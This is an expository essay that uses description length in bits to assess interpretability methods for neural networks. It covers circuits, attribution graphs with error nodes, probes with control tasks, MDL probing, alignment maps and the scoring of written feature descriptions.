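A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that supposedly performs some task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Researchers usually report its size as a number of nodes (the parts) or edges (the connections between them). If a network has 30,000 possible edges, specifying which 1,000 belong to a circuit takes about 6,300 bits. That is about 0.6 bits per prompt if the same circuit serves 10,000 prompts, but 6,300 bits per prompt if the analyst finds a new circuit for each one.

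The number of nodes in a circuit can be misleading when the nodes come from a learned dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that circuits of about 100 SAE entries explained most of the subject-verb agreement behaviour of Pythia-70M, a small model, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. The neurons are already part of the network, so they only have to be identified, and picking out 1,500 from, say, 12,000 takes about 6,500 bits. If each SAE entry is a vector of 512 numbers, writing down 100 of them at 7 bits per number takes about 358,000 bits. The dictionary can still give a shorter total description if many tasks share it, but the node counts alone are not evidence of that.

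To test a circuit, the analyst replaces the activations outside it, usually with zeros, averages over a data set, or activations from another input. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* considers a part whose output is the same non-zero value on all the task's data. If a circuit omits this part, replacing the part's output with zero would probably make the circuit look very bad. Replacing it with the output from another input would make the circuit look very good, because the value would not change.

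The receiver needs these replacement values to run the circuit. Suppose an analyst removes 130 parts of GPT-2 and replaces each with its average activation, a vector of 768 numbers. At 7 bits per number, the averages take about 700,000 bits, or ten times as many if the analyst stores separate averages for ten positions. The sender transmits these averages only once, like a dictionary. Activations taken from a different input for each test case add bits with every case, unless the receiver can compute them from an input that both sides already have. Replacing activations with zeros requires no stored numbers, and neither does parameter decomposition, because it removes weights instead of substituting activations.

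### Attribution graphs and error nodes

An attribution graph traces how the parts of a network influence one another on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build such graphs by replacing the layers between the attention steps with cross-layer transcoders. They call the transcoder entries features and draw an edge wherever one feature directly affects another. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for the letters D, A and G, and from there to the answer.

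Their transcoders for an 18-layer model have up to 10 million features, and on the order of a hundred are active at each token. Naming 100 out of 10 million takes about 1,800 bits. Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of edges. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

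Listing the edges can take far more bits than naming the nodes. For a ten-token prompt whose graph has 300 feature nodes and 20,000 edges, naming the nodes takes about 5,900 bits. Specifying which pairs of nodes are connected takes about 44,000 more, and giving each edge's strength at 7 bits per edge takes another 140,000. A receiver who has the network and the transcoder can recalculate the edges, but then both must be either included in the message or declared as shared knowledge.

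When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the original layers with their largest transcoder, its top prediction matched the 18-layer model's on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the model got wrong or was at least 80% confident about, so the figure could differ for ordinary text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts this version with the one researchers use for the graphs, which matches the original exactly on the prompt it was built for.

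The exact match comes from stored corrections. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the difference between each layer's true output and the transcoder's approximation at every token. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have edges leading out but none leading in, because nothing in the graph explains them. These residuals can take many more bits than the features. Suppose each correction has 768 numbers and the transcoder explains 80% of the variance in each of 17 layers. If the original outputs take 7 bits per number, the residual formula gives 5.84 bits per number for the corrections. That is about 76,000 bits per token, compared with about 2,500 bits for the names and strengths of 100 features.

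If a circuit of 100 readable nodes depends on error nodes, it does not completely describe the computation, even if its output is perfect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that in SAE circuits for Pythia-70M, removing the error nodes from the main pathway between layers severely disrupted the model.

Ameisen and colleagues also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values on the original prompt. They fix the factors that rescale activations in the same way. For a prompt of ten tokens, each attention head has 45 free numbers in its pattern, so 200 heads would have 9,000. The number grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, so the same heads would have 990,000 for 100 tokens. A receiver with the original network can recompute these values too, but the graph cannot explain them. In the graph for the acronym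 example, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends.

### A new graph for each prompt

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states that the version of the model with corrections behaves like the original only on the input it was made for, because the error terms are specific to that input. Another prompt needs new corrections, attention patterns and a new selection of nodes. Ameisen and colleagues compare their version to an approximation of a curve at one point, which may diverge from the curve elsewhere. They tested it by changing the strength of a feature and checking whether the original model responded as the graph predicted. The responses generally matched the predictions, with some deviations.

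Small graphs made for one prompt can look much better than they are, as with the 14 parts that predicted the closing bracket. Given "The princess lost", the language model of Bushnaq and colleagues predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They ran the same two searches for this prediction, without an adversary and with one:

| | Six subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to name them | 80 | 1,357 |
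| Probability of "her", everything else removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability of "her", adversarial removal | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The bits in the first row are for choosing from 9,972 subcomponents at each of three tokens. Both graphs give "her" a higher probability than the full model does. The search rewarded a high probability for the right word, so it could improve the score by discarding parts that favour other words, even though those parts belong to the computation that the graph is meant to explain. In their post on the work, Bushnaq and colleagues say that such results cast doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which remove parts at random or look for the largest set that a model can do without.

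A graph can take fewer bits to describe when the receiver already has the graph for a similar prompt. For "The prince lost", the search with an adversary kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which had appeared at the same positions in the graph for the princess. Naming all 160 from scratch takes about 1,433 bits, but a receiver who has the princess graph needs only about 802 to learn which of its nodes to keep and which 65 to add. The graph with six subcomponents also predicts "her" for "The lady lost" with no new selection, but it fails under adversarial removal.

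## Probes, alignment maps and written feature descriptions

Circuits and decompositions consist of a network's own parts, but researchers also explain networks in outside terms, such as parts of speech, the variables of an algorithm or English phrases. This requires a mapping from the network's activations to those terms. The analyst fits or writes the mapping after seeing the data, so the total code length should include the bits needed to describe it. Most scores omit those bits, so a mapping can store the answers itself without worsening the score.

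### Bits stored in a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Different words produce different activations, so a large enough probe can learn to recognize each word and store a label for it. High accuracy, which researchers often treat as evidence that the activations encode the property, can therefore come from these stored labels. A two-part code counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as part of the model, but accuracy doesn't include them.

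Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, on about 40,000 sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison they made up a control task. They gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn with the frequencies of the real ones, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. No rule connects words with random tags, so a probe can do well only by storing a table with an entry for each word. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

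| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned most of the random table, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Its roughly 1.07 million weights give it more than enough capacity to store the table, which takes at most 220,000 bits if the text contains 40,000 distinct words. But the number of weights is only a rough guide to memorization. The probe with ten hidden units learned more of the random tags than the linear probe did, with less than a quarter as many weights.

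Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes predicted the real tags slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that words are easier to identify from it.

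### Description-length probing

Selectivity is a difference between two percentages, so a scorer can't add it to a number of data bits. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both the probe and the labels in bits. In their setup, a sender has the labels and a receiver has only the activations. Their variational code transmits the probe's weights, each only as precisely as necessary, and then the labels. They also use a prequential code, which includes the probe's description length indirectly, through the probe's early errors.

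Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. Writing out the tags without any probe takes about 5,100 kilobits. Each cell below gives the result for real tags, then for random ones:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code, kilobits | Prequential code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
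| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Layer 0 represents each word without its context. At this layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can also depend on context, since *love* can be a noun or a verb. Both codes were still more than 60% longer for the random tags. The variational method also removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need. For layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random ones. Based on the published dimensions, the probe had about 40,000 weights for real tags and 307,000 for random ones.

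The code lengths were also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe settings on layer 0, accuracy ranked the wrong task higher in eight, while code length never did. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

Voita and Titov's variational and prequential codes agree on the main trends but not in every comparison, although the paper reports that they agree. Voita and Titov probed both the trained ELMo and a version whose upper layers had random weights. On coreference, which means deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for layer 2 was slightly longer for the trained model than for the random one (56.8 kilobits against 54.3), but the prequential code was shorter (55 against 65). An analyst who computes both codes and reports only the more convenient one is choosing the code after seeing the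 data.

In both codes, the sender and receiver already have the activations. The resulting code length measures how easily someone can read the labels from the activations. It does not measure how many bits the network needed to produce the activations.

### Probes since 2020

Control tasks soon drew objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible probe for a control task is "a pure memorizer", so the task looks little like real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt to the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task, 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether researchers can attribute all success on random labels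 to the probe, since the representation may also help.

Both repairs are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description-length probes.

Some newer probes have much less room for a lookup table. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies probes that consist of a single direction, the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Researchers apply the direction to other data without further training. If activations have 4,096 numbers, the direction takes about 29,000 bits at 7 bits per number, however many cases it classifies. The paper still runs controls with random labels and with random directions. It compares each result with the spread of its control, because the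 two controls differed more in spread than in average.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, extend the charge from the probe to everything added to a language model to make it perform a task. They measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when given access to the model's weights. Any training examples, extra weights or prompt in the program count towards its length, but the model and the standard Python libraries do not.

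Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, were enough for strong performance on some tasks. In a model with seven billion weights, 1% of the weights is 70 million numbers, or 1.1 billion bits at 16 bits each, more than 900 times as long as such a program. Earlier work had often described adaptation as small because it changed less than 1% of a model's weights. A program's errors don't add to its length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report how the length changes with the score instead of a single total.

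Even a probe with a very short code does not show that the network uses the property. The information may be present in the activations without affecting the output.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

To find out whether a network uses a variable, researchers change the activations and watch the output. For example, a network might be given four items and have to answer "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches and answers "yes" if the two results agree. To test whether the network works this way, the analyst runs it on two inputs, takes the activations that supposedly hold the first pair's result in one run, and copies them into the other. If the proposal is right, the output should change exactly as it would if the same variable were changed in the algorithm. The share of swaps that give the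 predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

A variable may be spread across many neurons, so the analyst usually first trains an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activations to give each variable its own coordinates. Most researchers allow only rotations and similar linear functions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if the map can be any reversible function. Under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task. Two of the conditions explain why:

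- Every input produces different activations in each layer, so the map can work out which input it is dealing with.
- In each layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output, so the map can select one that gives whatever output the algorithm prescribes.

The map can therefore contain a complete table of the algorithm's behaviour, with the network's activations as keys. Sutter and colleagues call this construction a form of extreme overfitting.

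Their experiments show that training can find powerful maps too, even for networks that can't do the task. On the task with two pairs, a map made of several neural-network layers reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would give 50%. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Models with 31 to 410 million parameters could be mapped perfectly onto the proposed algorithm before they had any training. The largest began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map it matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage.

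The search failed for an algorithm that copies the first item before computing the answer, where even the powerful maps stayed at about 50%. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but Sutter and colleagues think the maps they trained were too small to express it.

### Charging for the map

Interchange accuracy does not account for the map's description length. In the task with two pairs, each layer of the network has 16 activations, and the whole network has about 800 weights. A rotation of 16 numbers has 120 free parameters, which take 840 bits at 7 bits each. The powerful map had ten layers. If each of them contains two small networks with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs, the map has 5,120 weights. Also at 7 bits each, these take about 36,000 bits, more than six times as many as the network the map is used to explain.

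Encoding a full rotation of 1,024 activations also takes about 3.7 million bits, because it has 523,776 free parameters. If the variable lies along a single direction, the receiver only needs that direction, which takes about 7,200 bits. The code length therefore depends on how many coordinates the analyst assigns to the variable and on whether the map is linear.

Adding these bits to a list of failed swaps would still not give a fair total, because each map defines its own swaps and two maps are therefore tested on different data. The scorer would have to fix a set of interventions that does not depend on the map, or require both explanations to rebuild the same activations. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way yet to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and note that researchers never settled the same question in the earlier debate about probes.

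Testing on held-out data helps only partly. The maps for random networks passed on inputs left out of training, because a map that has learned to compare items can also compare new ones. With the mango sentences, the maps failed when the training and test sentences used different names, which a scorer who reused the same names would have missed.

### Replies to the theorem

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies to Sutter and colleagues. It accepts that any network may implement any suitable algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map tells an analyst how to control the output. But it denies that every such match is a good explanation. Researchers want to predict what a network will do on new inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is little help with that. The paper compares the theorem with a philosophical argument that Hilary Putnam and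 John Searle used to challenge loose definitions of computation.

The paper favors maps that reflect how the system itself works, and treats linear maps as a reasonable guide to these. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a variable of this kind non-linearly. It also predicts that the right restriction will vary between systems and tasks. Analysts therefore have to choose a restriction, and they should do so before they see which maps succeed.

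A restricted map can fail, so its successes are more informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used rotations to search for the carried digit in a language model doing addition. On new problems, the swaps it tested produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also allowed only linear maps and tested them on new interventions.

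Short maps can also be wrong. The forum post *small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic* describes a system with two inputs that always happen to be equal. Only the first affects the output, but a map that assigns the effect to the second passes every test on these data. This map is as long as the correct one, so charging for length doesn't separate them, but changing one input without the other does. A commenter proposed attaching the condition "the inputs are equal" to the explanation. The author replied that the condition would make the explanation's predictions correct without making it a good account of the mechanism.

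### Scoring written descriptions

Many features in a sparse autoencoder are interpreted using a short English description, usually written by another language model. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to score such descriptions for single neurons. GPT-4 wrote a description, and a model then used it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a text. The score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations.

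Researchers still use this method, now known as simulation, along with others that take less compute. In detection, a judge model reads the description and decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate it. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that both favour broad descriptions, because narrow ones miss real activations. It also uses a score called clarity, for which a model writes new examples from the description. Clarity favours narrow descriptions, because broad ones lead to examples that don't activate the feature. None of these scores penalizes length, so an exact but very long list of tokens can do well on all of them.

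Longer descriptions do tend to score better. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) asked for descriptions of at most 15, 30 or 60 words for 2,240 features:

| Words requested | Average words written | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.0 | 57.3% |
| 30 | 29.3 | 58.9% |
| 60 | 35.5 | 60.2% |

If each word is one token from a vocabulary of 50,257, the extra 12 words take about 194 bits. The accuracy figures include the 2.9-point gain from the longest descriptions but leave out those bits.

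*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) limited descriptions to ten words, which lowered simulation scores for the model Apertus-8B but made little difference for the much smaller Pythia-160M. Simulation scores for the same feature also varied widely between repeated draws, so a small gain from a longer description may be noise.

### A phrase against a list of 40 tokens

Suppose that a feature is active on some of the tokens in a text of 100,000. One analyst describes it as "names of plants and their parts", which is six tokens long and takes 94 bits. Another lists 40 tokens from the text, such as *oak* and *leaf*. Naming them as a set takes 466 bits. The receiver has the text and knows English, so only the description and its errors remain to be sent. With an exception list for the errors, the totals are:

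| Text and description | Description bits | Errors | Error bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 tokens, phrase | 94 | 60 | 741 | 835 |
| First 100,000 tokens, list | 466 | 30 | 407 | 873 |
| 200,000 tokens, phrase | 94 | 120 | 1,470 | 1,564 |
| 200,000 tokens, list still as accurate | 466 | 60 | 802 | 1,268 |
| 200,000 tokens, list misses new plants | 466 | 150 | 1,786 | 2,252 |

On the first text, the list makes half as many errors as the phrase, so it scores better on every accuracy measure, but its total code length is slightly longer. The next 100,000 tokens help show which description is better. If the feature responds only to those 40 tokens, the list stays accurate and soon has the shorter total. If the feature responds to plants in general, the new text will contain plants that are not on the list, and the phrase will have a much shorter total. A list of tokens can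 therefore be the right explanation of a feature, as long as the scorer counts the list's bits and includes text that the analyst did not use to choose the tokens.

Descriptions that quote examples are even longer. Quoting five passages of 20 tokens each takes about 1,560 bits, nearly twice the phrase's total on the first text. If the test includes the same passages, the judge can match them without learning anything about the feature.

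The mix of test texts also matters. Suppose a feature is active on only 100 of 100,000 tokens, and a broad description matches all of those and 1,000 others. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the description is 99.5% accurate. But listing its 1,000 errors in the whole text takes about 8,090 bits, while listing the 100 active tokens without any description takes only 1,153. The description is still useful for narrowing the search to 1,100 tokens. Picking out the 100 active ones from those takes about 500 bits, plus the bits for the description itself.

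A judge may also use information that isn't in the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines test passages in which the strongest activation tends to sit in the middle. In a test that stitched four such snippets together, one scorer reached 0.476, while a rule that ignored the description and always predicted activity at the centre of each snippet reached 0.496. The layout of the passages had become shared knowledge, available without the description. When the scorer was given shuffled descriptions, a control much like Hewitt and Liang's random tags, its detection accuracy fell to 0.504, about the level of guessing, so its results in that test had depended on the descriptions.

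### Conciseness as an explanatory virtue

*Evaluating Explanations* offers a broader standard, the Explanatory Virtues Framework, which collects properties that philosophers of science value in explanations. It distinguishes three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness is its description length in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. The framework rates methods higher if they use conciseness or complexity. The paper notes that parsimony depends on what counts as an entity. For example, the plant list could count as 40 entities or as one.

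The framework measures conciseness relative to a background theory, which plays the same role as shared knowledge. Success on new data is a separate criterion, called fruitfulness, so the list's failure on new plants would count separately from its length.

Another virtue combines accuracy with simplicity. An explanation $E$ is "hard to vary" if no small edit increases

$$\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

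where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation gives to the data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. With logarithms to base 2 and $k$ in bits, this is the total length of a two-part code with a minus sign, so the best explanation by this measure is the one with the shortest total.

But the definition only compares an explanation with its close neighbours. Deleting one token from the plant list saves 10.3 bits, but each active position that the list then misses adds at least 11.6 bits. If every listed token marks at least one active position and no inactive ones, no deletion shortens the total. The list can therefore be hard to vary on the first text, even though the phrase "names of plants and their parts" gives a shorter total, because no small edit turns the 40 plant names into that phrase. A scorer has to compare very different explanations as well as edited versions of the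 same one.

The framework also measures how ad hoc an addition is, using $P(H) - P(H \mid E, B)$, where $H$ is the new clause, $E$ the original explanation and $B$ the background theory. Adding *Tuesday* to the plant list is ad hoc because nothing about plants makes it likely. But this difference can't exceed $P(H)$, which is about 0.00002 for one token out of 50,257, so 40 arbitrary additions would score less than 0.001 in total. In a code based on $P(H \mid E, B)$, each of them would add more than 15.6 bits.
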